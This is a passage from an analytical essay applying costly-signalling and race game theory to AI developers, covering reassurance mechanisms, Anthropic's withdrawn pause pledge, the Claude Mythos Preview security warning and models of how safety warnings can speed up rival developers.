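The costs can differ by that much when the sender shares something that an exploiter would have used against its rival. Suppose a developer has a technical lead. Sharing the method behind it costs a trustworthy developer 1 in lost sales, but it costs an exploitative developer 6, because it gives away the lead that developer meant to use. The trustworthy developer shares, because it ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 instead of the 1 it would get by keeping the method to itself. The exploitative developer doesn't, because it would end up with 6 − 6 = 0 instead of 1. Since only the trustworthy developer shares, a single act of sharing is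 enough to convince the rival.

The effort that goes into shared information is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals about a company's intent. A public library of safety tests might take fifty people a year to build, but an exploitative company would spend about as much on it as a trustworthy one. A private warning to a rival about a flaw that would let intruders copy its models might take an afternoon to write. A trustworthy company gives up almost nothing by sending the warning, whereas an exploitative company gives up the chance to copy the models itself. The warning is weaker evidence if the rival suspects that the sender is keeping a second flaw in reserve, or is reporting one that the rival was about to find anyway.

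The figure of 6 depends on the assumption that the exploitative developer values its lead whatever it does next. If it valued the lead only as a means of exploiting its rival, it might share the method at a cost of 1, find it could no longer exploit the rival, and cooperate for a payoff of 4 − 1 = 3. The rival would then be safer, though it would be wrong to infer good character from the sharing.

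*Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes between two effects an act can have, which are informing others about the sender's preferences and changing what the sender stands to gain later. The extreme case of the second is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step after which the sender would find exploitation very difficult or impossible. Sharing one method rarely provides such a guarantee, since the sender may develop another.

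### Four ways to pay

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways a state can make its readiness to fight credible. A state that sinks costs incurs them at once, whatever it does later, while a state that ties its hands incurs them only if it later breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noted that these mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. The other two combinations are instalment costs and reducible costs. The table applies all four mechanisms to sharing.

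| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct affect the cost? | Example of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Publishing a valuable method |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying for evaluators' access year after year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Pledging publicly to report every serious incident |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving assets in escrow, with a third party that returns them if the sender complies |

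The two kinds of cost that depend on later conduct fall mainly on senders that plan to misbehave. Suppose a developer pledges to report every serious incident and its rival cooperates in response. A trustworthy developer keeps the pledge and incurs no penalty. An exploitative developer gets 4 if it keeps the pledge and 6 minus the penalty if it breaks it, so it will keep the pledge if the penalty is more than 2. The rival still can't tell the two types apart, but it doesn't need to, because both make the pledge and keep it. If the penalty is less than 2, both types make the pledge and the exploitative one breaks it, so the pledge is little better than cheap talk.

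Sunk and instalment costs do not discourage a later breach. They help a rival judge intent only if incurring them hurts an exploiter more than a cooperator, as giving away a weapon does. OpenAI described its September 2026 pause in training as costly, but a company would stop training a model that it thought might damage its own business whether it meant to cooperate with rivals or exploit them.

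Quek also distinguishes instalments that the sender can't avoid from those it can stop paying. The cost of maintaining a foreign military base is unavoidable if dismantling the base would cost even more. The cost of giving evaluators access is avoidable if the company can withdraw that access at any time, as Gyges argued that Anthropic could with METR. The company's intention to keep granting access is then only a promise, and it needs something like a contract with penalties to be credible. Without that, a rival should count only the months of access that the company has already granted.

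Real signals often combine several mechanisms. A developer that publishes a safety method and promises to publish its successors has sunk a cost by publishing and tied its hands with the promise. The publication may be convincing even if the promise isn't.

In December 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people react to each kind of cost. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The cost of the threat was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, but reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

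That result only tentatively favours escrow over publication. Participants judged a threat by an imaginary country, whereas a developer that shares information is trying to show that it is harmless. The experiment also let X recover its entire cost by carrying out the threat, and few real arrangements would be so simple.

### How much to risk first

A developer may hesitate to share anything an exploiter would value, because its rival might be one. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) addresses this problem by dividing the relationship into two rounds. In the first round, the two sides risk only part of what is at stake, and each sees what the other did before deciding whether to cooperate in the second. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

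The first exposure has to be large enough that an exploiter would take advantage of it at once, but small enough that a trustworthy party will risk it. For example, suppose each developer thinks the other has a 50% chance of being trustworthy and takes cooperation in the first round as proof that it is. Suppose also that payoffs in the first round are 60% of those in the table above, and payoffs in the second are 40%.

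An exploitative developer could cooperate in the first round and exploit its rival in the second. This earns 60% of 4 plus 40% of 6, or 4.8, against a trustworthy rival. Against another exploiter it earns −0.2, because it cooperates alone in the first round and both defect in the second. The average is 2.3. If the developer exploits its rival immediately, it earns 60% of 6 plus 40% of 1, or 4, against a trustworthy rival and 1 against an exploiter, which averages 2.5. It therefore does better by exploiting its rival in the first round, which reveals its intent.

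The next table gives the average payoffs for three ways of dividing the stakes.

| Share of the stakes in the first round | Trustworthy: cooperate | Trustworthy: hold back | Exploitative: play along, then exploit | Exploitative: exploit at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.75 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.25 |

If the first round carries 30% of the stakes, the exploiter prefers to wait before defecting, so its good behaviour in that round doesn't distinguish it from a trustworthy developer. At 90%, even the trustworthy developer holds back, because it would lose too much if its rival turned out to be exploitative. The first round works as a test if it carries between about 56% and 75% of the stakes. Two trustworthy developers then cooperate throughout and get 4 each. In a single round they would both have defected, since 50% is below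 the trust threshold.

Dividing the stakes into rounds can't overcome extreme distrust. If each developer gives the other less than about a 27% chance of being trustworthy, any first round large enough to tempt an exploiter would be too large for a trustworthy developer to risk.

A first exchange of papers that nobody could misuse risks far too little to be a credible sign of good intent. It may help the two companies' staff get to know each other, but a developer that planned to exploit its rival would take part just as readily. A disclosure can also risk too much when the information is hard to divide. A developer can't disclose only 60% of a method if the first half lets its rival work out the rest. It could instead disclose something older, such as how it trained a model two generations back, as long as a rival could still do some damage with it.

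The first risk a company takes should also concern the issue on which its rival needs reassurance. Kydd suggested that two states might begin with a trade treaty and move on to a security treaty once they trusted each other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, objects that two states' goals may be compatible on one issue and incompatible on another. Similarly, an AI company might share honest results about biological weapons because a disaster caused by any company would hurt the whole industry, yet still exploit a rival that slowed its own research. The rival would therefore learn little from those results about whether it could safely slow down.

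### Why honest senders usually pay too

A pledge with a penalty for breaking it seems ideal because it costs nothing to a sender that keeps its word, but Yoder found few such signals in the theoretical literature on reassurance. The main signals in that literature also impose costs on states with good intentions. A state that reduces its forces becomes more vulnerable to third parties. An arms-control agreement is a convincing sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself.

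Signaling resolve is easier than signaling good intent. A resolute state that buys weapons to show it will fight can use them if it does, so it recovers part of the cost. But an AI developer that shares a valuable method to reassure one rival becomes weaker relative to all its rivals, including any that share nothing in return.

Audiences also do less to make reassuring promises credible than they do for threats. In Fearon's account, leaders tie their hands by making public threats, because voters may punish them for backing down. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking a reassuring promise than for abandoning a threat, or did not punish the broken promise at all. A public that dislikes the other country may be pleased to see the promise broken. Investors could be similarly pleased when a company gives up a promise to go slowly. Safety researchers, some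 of the company's staff and perhaps regulators are the most likely to object, and how much the company loses depends on how much it needs them.

Because signals are costly for honest senders too, many will send only weak ones, which exploiters can copy at little cost, and others will send none. In the example above, a trustworthy developer keeps its method to itself if sharing would cost it more than 3. It may also leave the work to others. Yoder describes how Britain struggled in the late nineteenth century to tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy, or supported one but was content to let Britain bear the cost. A small AI laboratory that publishes little safety research may likewise be relying on larger ones to do it.

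Yoder's other concern is the sender whose power is growing. A weak state has good reason to cooperate even if its aims are hostile, because stronger states could otherwise stop its rise. American observers in the early 2000s knew that while China depended on American tolerance, it would behave much the same whether it was hostile or friendly. Similarly, a developer that shares generously when it is behind may stop once it is ahead. Sharing is better evidence of good intent when it comes from a leader that could already exploit its rivals.

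A receiver can reduce the incentive to pretend by keeping some precautions in place however friendly the sender appears, which Yoder calls limited containment. If the precautions reduce an exploiter's payoff from 6 to 4.5 and leave the other payoffs unchanged, being trusted is worth 3.5 to the exploiter instead of 5. A signal then has to cost the exploiter only about 1.2 times as much as it costs a trustworthy sender, compared with 1.7 times without the precautions. In practice, the precautions might also reduce the payoffs of trustworthy senders, and too many precautions would defeat the purpose of cooperating.

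### When the winner could take everything

Exploitation is worth 6 in the example, but it could be worth much more if, as some people expect, the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage over every other. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, covers that case, in which adversaries of the United States might start a war to prevent it from gaining the advantage. Patell and Guest take no position on whether such an advantage is possible, but note that fear of it could be dangerous even if it isn't.

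In its model, a state that may be restrained or aggressive first sends a signal. An adversary then decides whether to attack before the state becomes dominant. If the adversary waits, the state becomes dominant and chooses whether to use its advantage. For example, peace might be worth 0 to the state and an early war −2, while using the advantage would be worth 5 to an aggressive state and 0 to a restrained one.

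A restrained state will accept a cost of up to 2 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will accept up to 7, because it avoids the war and also gets the chance to dominate. Sunk costs therefore can't distinguish the two, since the aggressive state will bear any sunk cost that the restrained state can, then wait for its chance to dominate. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it uses its advantage.

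Tying hands and reducible costs can still work, because they make using the advantage less attractive. In this example the penalty has to be at least 5. Both kinds of state would then promise restraint and keep the promise, so the adversary would be safe without learning which kind it faced. The two kinds would behave differently only under special conditions, such as when the aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war, perhaps because it expects others to catch up and threaten it.

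Patell and Guest doubt that a sufficient penalty exists. One difficulty, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a sum that seems enormous today may be trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer. Foreign disapproval may also matter less to a state that no longer depends on anyone. They suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country beyond American control, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Because the chips would be useful there, they could stay indefinitely, so the state couldn't wait to get them back before attacking. An aggressive state might try to recapture them, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its adversary.

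The second difficulty is the type-shift problem. Leaders leave office and change their minds, and power may make them more aggressive, so a state that is sincere today can be dangerous in five years. Suppose the adversary would lose 2 units of value in a war and 10 if the other state dominated it. If the adversary thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the other state, though restrained now, will turn aggressive, it does better to attack now, even after a signal that proves the state's present intentions.

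Companies have the same problem, because a developer can replace its chief executive, come under pressure from new shareholders or be bought. What it shared before such a change is weaker evidence of its intent afterwards, unless the shared information still limits what the company can do.

An adversary is easier to reassure when it is unsure about the decisive advantage. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it. If the adversary in the example thinks the advantage has only a 50% chance of appearing, its expected loss from a state that turns aggressive falls from 10 to 5. It will then tolerate a 40% risk of such a change before it prefers war. Aggressive states can still bear any sunk cost that restrained ones can, but the adversary needs less reassurance. If it expects to catch up eventually, a commitment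 only has to last until then.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer's view of the race affects how far its rivals can trust it. If a company expects that the first firm to automate AI research will outgrow all the others, it has little reason to worry about its reputation with rivals afterwards. It has more reason to worry if it expects its lead to last six months, because it will then need their goodwill again.

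### GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined two attempts companies made to signal caution before the race became this intense. It also applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI policy. For example, public commitments to test models tie a company's hands, and long-term accounting for the chips in data centres is an instalment cost.

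Some of its other examples fit less well. The report counts investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, as a reducible cost. But a company can recover that investment by selling a more reliable product, whether or not it treats its rivals fairly, so an exploitative company would be as willing as a fair one to make it.

The first attempt was OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. CSET found that researchers interested in those risks received it well, but that it was less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a model that its customers already used widely. Competitors responded by trying to speed up or get around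 their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" for faster releases.

Outsiders thus inferred more from an act OpenAI hadn't meant as a signal than from one it had. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists this among its general lessons, along with a warning that companies may think about signalling costs differently from governments. The system card would have been weak evidence even without ChatGPT. It took staff time and exposed some embarrassing results, but an exploitative company with a major product to launch could easily have accepted both.

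The second attempt was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET regarded this as more successful because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging the kind of rush that followed ChatGPT's release. CSET classified the lost revenue as an instalment cost.

Delay meets Spence's condition better than a system card does. An exploitative company would have wanted to use an early lead to capture customers and investors, so it would have lost more by waiting. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a product back, hasn't finished it, or can't afford to run it. The delay also ended once a competitor had moved, so it revealed little about what Anthropic would do with a lead that nobody else was about to close.

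Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, which compared the company unfavourably with a competitor. She later said that the board's conflict with Sam Altman came to a head after the report appeared (Fortune, 2024). She also alleged that the four directors who dismissed him had decided they "just couldn't believe" what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If her account is right, even directors with legal authority over the company struggled to check its chief executive's assurances, and a rival would have found it harder.

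### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic tied its hands more explicitly in September 2023, when its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the dangers of those models. The commitment was public and applied regardless of what competitors did. People who worried about a race took it seriously because Anthropic could have lost a great deal by keeping it under pressure.

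Critics doubted that Anthropic's promises were firm enough to bind it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, argued that the company had promised to sound the alarm or press for a pause if the evidence became bad enough, but had never clearly explained how it would decide to stop. It also described the board, and the trust that appoints some of its members, as weak and open to investors' influence. The first criticism matters most for tying hands, because outsiders can't punish a company for breaking a promise if they can't tell when it has been broken.

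In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the world could become less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

The payoff table gives this argument some support, since even a trustworthy developer does better by defecting if its rival defects. A trustworthy company that had promised to pause regardless of what others did might therefore regret the promise once it expected them to carry on. An exploitative company would have offered the same explanation, so Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pledge is weak evidence of its type. The decision is stronger evidence of how little the pledge bound Anthropic, which evidently expected to lose less by withdrawing it than by keeping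 it. Rivals should therefore give less weight to any future promise backed only by Anthropic's reputation.

Public criticism grew nine months later, on 18 November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who signed. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories.

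Tying hands relies on this kind of penalty, but this one came long after the decision and was also a response to other complaints. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have been punishing Anthropic for its unwillingness to pause. A company considering a similar pledge would find it hard to use this episode to predict the penalty for breaking it.

Anthropic did at least change its policy openly. A rival that had relied on the pledge could see in February that it no longer applied and adjust its own plans. A company that secretly ignored such a pledge would do more harm, because its rivals would keep holding back after it had resumed racing.

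## What does a safety disclosure tell a rival about the sender's progress?

Anthropic's rivals learned something about its plans when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and two months later they learned something about its progress from a safety announcement. Proof that a model is dangerous is usually also evidence that its developer has built something powerful. A developer that warns the public may therefore set off pursuit, in which a rival decides to speed up its own research after learning that the developer may be ahead.

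### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first. One of the partners, Google, also builds frontier models.

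Outsiders could check some of this at once, because Anthropic published technical details of flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. Anthropic could therefore show later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

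The announcement also described the model's abilities directly. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a variety of coding tasks, and that its hacking skill came from its general strength in coding and reasoning. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic added that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which is unlikely to have reassured a Chinese developer.

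Two weeks later, Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic had in fact offered participants up to $100 million in free credits for the model, after which they would have to pay.

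Altman runs an Anthropic competitor and has issued stark warnings about AI himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's restrictions in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Altman and Willison could both be right, because a true warning can also bring in customers.

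### What OpenAI did next

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI extended special access for security work to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model with fewer restrictions on such work. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, wrote that the new model appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Anthropic and presents the expansion as the next step in a programme that began in February.

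Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI changed its plans because of Anthropic's warning. They would need to see OpenAI's schedule for training and releasing models as it stood before 7 April. Even a change of schedule might not count as pursuit, because OpenAI might have made it to give defenders better tools rather than to rush out a more capable model. And if OpenAI did rush, it may have been reacting to Anthropic's benchmark scores rather than to the hazard Anthropic warned about.

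OpenAI has been more open about a later case. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that on 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics. That day they set a new internal model, which was performing unusually well, to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, the system had settled whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also reported that the rumours came before the effort.

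The rumours were about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a related problem, not the one OpenAI's system solved. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that word of their method had reached OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. Whichever account is right, OpenAI redirected a large research effort within a day because of inaccurate news about a rival's progress. Unlike this gossip about mathematics, though, a safety warning also gives a rival a reason to be careful.

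### A warning that proves only the hazard

Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China weighs these two effects in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Ding's model leaves out the benchmark scores, so a warning proves only that the hazard exists. Any pursuit by the rival must then come from what it infers from the hazard and from the decision to warn.

The game begins when a developer tests its model and privately learns whether the model has a dangerous ability. The developer also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has a valuable lead that its rival could still close. Dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects. A developer that finds one can publish the evidence or stay silent, but a developer that finds none can't fake a warning. If the developer publishes a warning, defenders reduce the danger, for example by repairing software. The rival sees whether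 there was a warning and either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also has a downside of 3 in either case, which rises to 5 once the rival knows about the hazard, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident. After a warning, speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the sender is advanced is at least 5/10, so the threshold that Ding calls *u* is 0.5. Suppose also that the chance that a developer with a hazard is advanced is *q* = 0.6. Before any warning, the rival thinks the sender is too unlikely to be advanced for speeding up to be worthwhile.

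The sender's gain from warning the rival, *b*, includes its own interest in avoiding an accident and any outside reward. The sender gives up between 0 and *C* = 10 to prepare the warning, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, a less advanced sender loses *K*<sub>L</sub> = 1 and an advanced one loses *K*<sub>H</sub> = 2, because its lead is more valuable.

Now let *b* = 2. If the rival never sped up after warnings, both kinds of developer would warn whenever preparation cost less than 2, which is 20% of the time. The rival would then put the chance that a sender was advanced at 60% and would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up after warnings, advanced developers would never warn, since the expected loss would cancel the gain. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

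The balance lies in between. If the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced developers warn 10% of the time and the others 15%. The chance that a sender is advanced is then

(0.6 × 0.10) / (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.5,

which leaves the rival indifferent. Ding's general formula for the probability of pursuit is *x* = *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*).

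In this example *b*† = 2 + 2 = 4, so *x* = 2/4. The formula applies only when *q* is above *u*. If *q* is below *u*, a hazard is such weak evidence of progress that the rival never speeds up.

A company probably wouldn't set its research schedule at random. But Ding shows that the results are much the same if there are many possible rivals with slightly different costs, some of which speed up after a given warning while others don't.

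In this model, the rival fully believes the warning about the hazard but discounts the implied chance that the sender is advanced from 60% to 50%, because it knows that advanced developers tend to withhold warnings. When a warning would cost 1.2 to prepare, a less advanced developer publishes it and an advanced one stays silent, even though their evidence is identical. A rival that took silence as a sign of bad character would therefore judge the leader most harshly, because the leader has the most to lose by speaking.

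### Paying for warnings

Governments or foundations might reward warnings to encourage them. Raising *b* from 2 to 3 does produce more warnings. If the rival still sped up after half of them, advanced developers would warn 20% of the time and the others 25%, and the chance that a sender was advanced would rise to about 55%. The rival would then always do better by speeding up. As it speeds up more often, some advanced developers go back to staying silent, until the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings. At that point, advanced developers warn 15% of the time and the others 22.5%.

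The rival's belief is back at exactly 50%, but its behaviour has changed. The share of hazards that lead to both a warning and pursuit has risen from 6% to 13.5%. An official who checked only whether the published warnings were accurate and came from the same kinds of companies would see nothing wrong.

The belief stays constant only because all rivals in the example have the same threshold. When their costs differ, warnings and pursuit still rise together, but a larger reward also raises the belief, though by less than it would if rivals did not react.

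### Adding a confidential channel

A developer could instead report to defenders through a channel that its rival can't see. Such a report might reach fewer defenders, so suppose it is worth 1.6 to the sender and a public warning is worth 2. An advanced developer that goes public gains an extra 0.4 but risks losing 2 to pursuit. It is indifferent between the two options when the chance of pursuit is 0.4/2, or 20%.

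The rival therefore speeds up after 20% of public warnings, down from 50%. Less advanced developers that report all do so publicly, while a quarter of the advanced developers that report do so in confidence. The other advanced developers keep reporting publicly because, if too many switched to confidential reports, the rival would stop speeding up after public warnings and those who had switched would want to switch back. Both kinds of developer also report more often than before, with advanced developers reporting 16% of the time and less advanced ones 18%. In Ding's own example, adding the confidential channel means the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and it reduces accident risk by more than six times as much as public warnings alone.

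A confidential channel also makes rewards safer. If both kinds of report earn the same reward, the difference between them stays at 0.4 and the chance of pursuit stays at 20%, however large the reward. But these results hold only if the rival never sees the confidential reports, a condition that closed industry groups can't meet if their members are the rivals. A confidential channel that reached very few defenders could also do less good than public warnings, even after allowing for pursuit.

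### When warnings make accidents less likely

Ding's third result concerns the physical danger. Suppose that a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, that pursuit raises it by 4, and that an accident would reduce the sender's payoff by 25. The protection is worth 0.75 to the sender. With no outside reward, *b* is 0.75 and pursuit follows about 19% of warnings. Each warning lowers the danger by 3 points through protection and raises it by an average of 0.75 points through pursuit.

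Warnings help on balance because of the sender's incentives, not because of the particular numbers. The sender would also suffer in an accident, and it has to pay to prepare the warning and may lose business to a faster rival. If it chooses to warn when the only reward is a safer world, it must expect the protection to outweigh the extra danger from a rival trying to catch up. Outside rewards remove that guarantee, because a developer may then warn for the money.

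The table uses the same numbers to show what happens as the reward grows. The last column averages the change over all hazards found, including those developers don't disclose.

| Outside reward | Hazards that lead to a warning | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk per hazard, percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.5% | 19% | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 37.5% | −0.14 |
| 1.25 | 12% | 50% | −0.12 |
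| 2.25 | 18% | 75% | 0 |
| 3.25 | 24% | 100% | +0.24 |

Developers warn too rarely because they ignore the harm an accident would do to everyone else, so a small reward helps. The best reward here is 0.75. At 2.25 the extra pursuit cancels the benefit, and above that the public would be safer if nobody could issue warnings. A developer that would lose enough in an accident needs no reward, and giving it one does harm.

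Compulsory publication would do even worse in this example. Every hazard would become public, so the rival would no longer need to allow for the sender choosing which ones to disclose. The rival would estimate a 60% chance that the sender was advanced and would speed up every time. Publishing each hazard would then add 3 points of protection and 4 points of danger. The calculation leaves out any effect the rule might have on which tests developers run.

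Several of Ding's assumptions limit how far these figures can be trusted. The model covers one warning and one decision by the rival, and it measures accidents but not any benefit from faster innovation. The guarantee about unrewarded warnings also fails if warning protects the sender's own customers while pursuit endangers people the sender doesn't care about. If warnings earn no reward, developers may all stay silent for fear that a rival would read any warning as certain proof of a lead. Ding argues that this silence is unstable because less advanced developers have the most to gain by breaking it, so a rival should guess that an unexpected warning came from one of them.

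### What an unrewarded warning shows about intent

The developers in Ding's model differ in their progress, not in whether they are trustworthy or exploitative, but the argument about accident risk still bears on motive. Suppose an advanced developer expects pursuit after half of all warnings, for an average loss of 1 per warning, and must spend 0.3 preparing its evidence. If it warns without any outside reward, preventing an accident must be worth at least 1.3 to it. If it expects publicity worth 1.25, the warning shows only that preventing an accident is worth at least 0.05 to it.

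A rival can learn more about a sender's concern for safety from a warning that brought the sender no benefit besides safety. That concern is some evidence that the sender is cooperative, but it isn't proof, since an exploitative developer may also fear a wave of cyberattacks.

Anthropic benefited greatly from its warning, which drew attention to its best model and introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers. But the company also gave up revenue by withholding the model from general sale, at least for a while. By October it was offering its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through a wider programme. Outsiders can't tell whether the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, so they can neither confirm nor dismiss Altman's accusation. The warning is good evidence of the hazard but only modest evidence that Anthropic would restrain itself for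 a rival's sake.

A developer that had reported dangerous findings to defenders for months without telling the press would give clearer evidence of cooperative intent. But its rivals wouldn't know about the reports, so the warnings least likely to be self-serving can't build trust when they are made. An evaluator or public body could confirm them later. Ding suggests that such a body keep confidential records of compulsory tests and compare them with what companies publish, which would show what each company had left out.

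### Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined whether news of progress is harmful at all. It modelled a race in which each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if the team took less care. The teams also vary in enmity, or how much they would mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

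Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams. Capability ranges from 0 to 2 in the first row and from 0 to 1 in the second. Safety ranges from 0 to 1 in both, so cutting corners helps a team relatively more in the second row.

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability up to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
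| Capability up to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Both races are safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When both capabilities are public, the leader can be careful if its lead is wide but not if the other team is close behind. Whether this is safer than each team knowing only its own capability depends on the race, as the two rows show. AI companies can't choose complete ignorance, because they test their own models.

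Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allowed for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, the benefit of learning that the gap between teams is wide outweighs the danger of learning that it is narrow.

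Learning about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief Nikita Khrushchev encouraged by boasting about Soviet production, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so honest information might have slowed the race. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed him how far the Soviets had got. An American satellite followed within four months.

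Mythos Preview looks more like Sputnik, because it was a public demonstration in a race whose leaders are close together. The danger depends partly on how decisive the companies think the race is. A developer that expects that the first firm to automate AI research will pull away from everyone else would treat a small gap as an emergency.

Learning that it is behind may affect how safely a developer works, as well as how fast. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The experiment tested whether the level of risk, the players' own attitudes to risk or their position in the race explained unsafe choices, and found that falling behind drove them. Companies may react less sharply because, unlike the players,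 they have safety staff and regulators to answer to. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives a more hopeful result for some laggards, since one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

News of progress can persuade a rival to give up. Kocourek and Kováč, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2026), work out when a firm that announces a breakthrough discourages its competitor from continuing. Ding's model assumes that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were too large for that, a warning would deter the rival, and the most advanced developers would have the strongest reason to issue one. A warning from a developer that far ahead would then help it win the race, so it would be a poor sign of cooperative intent.

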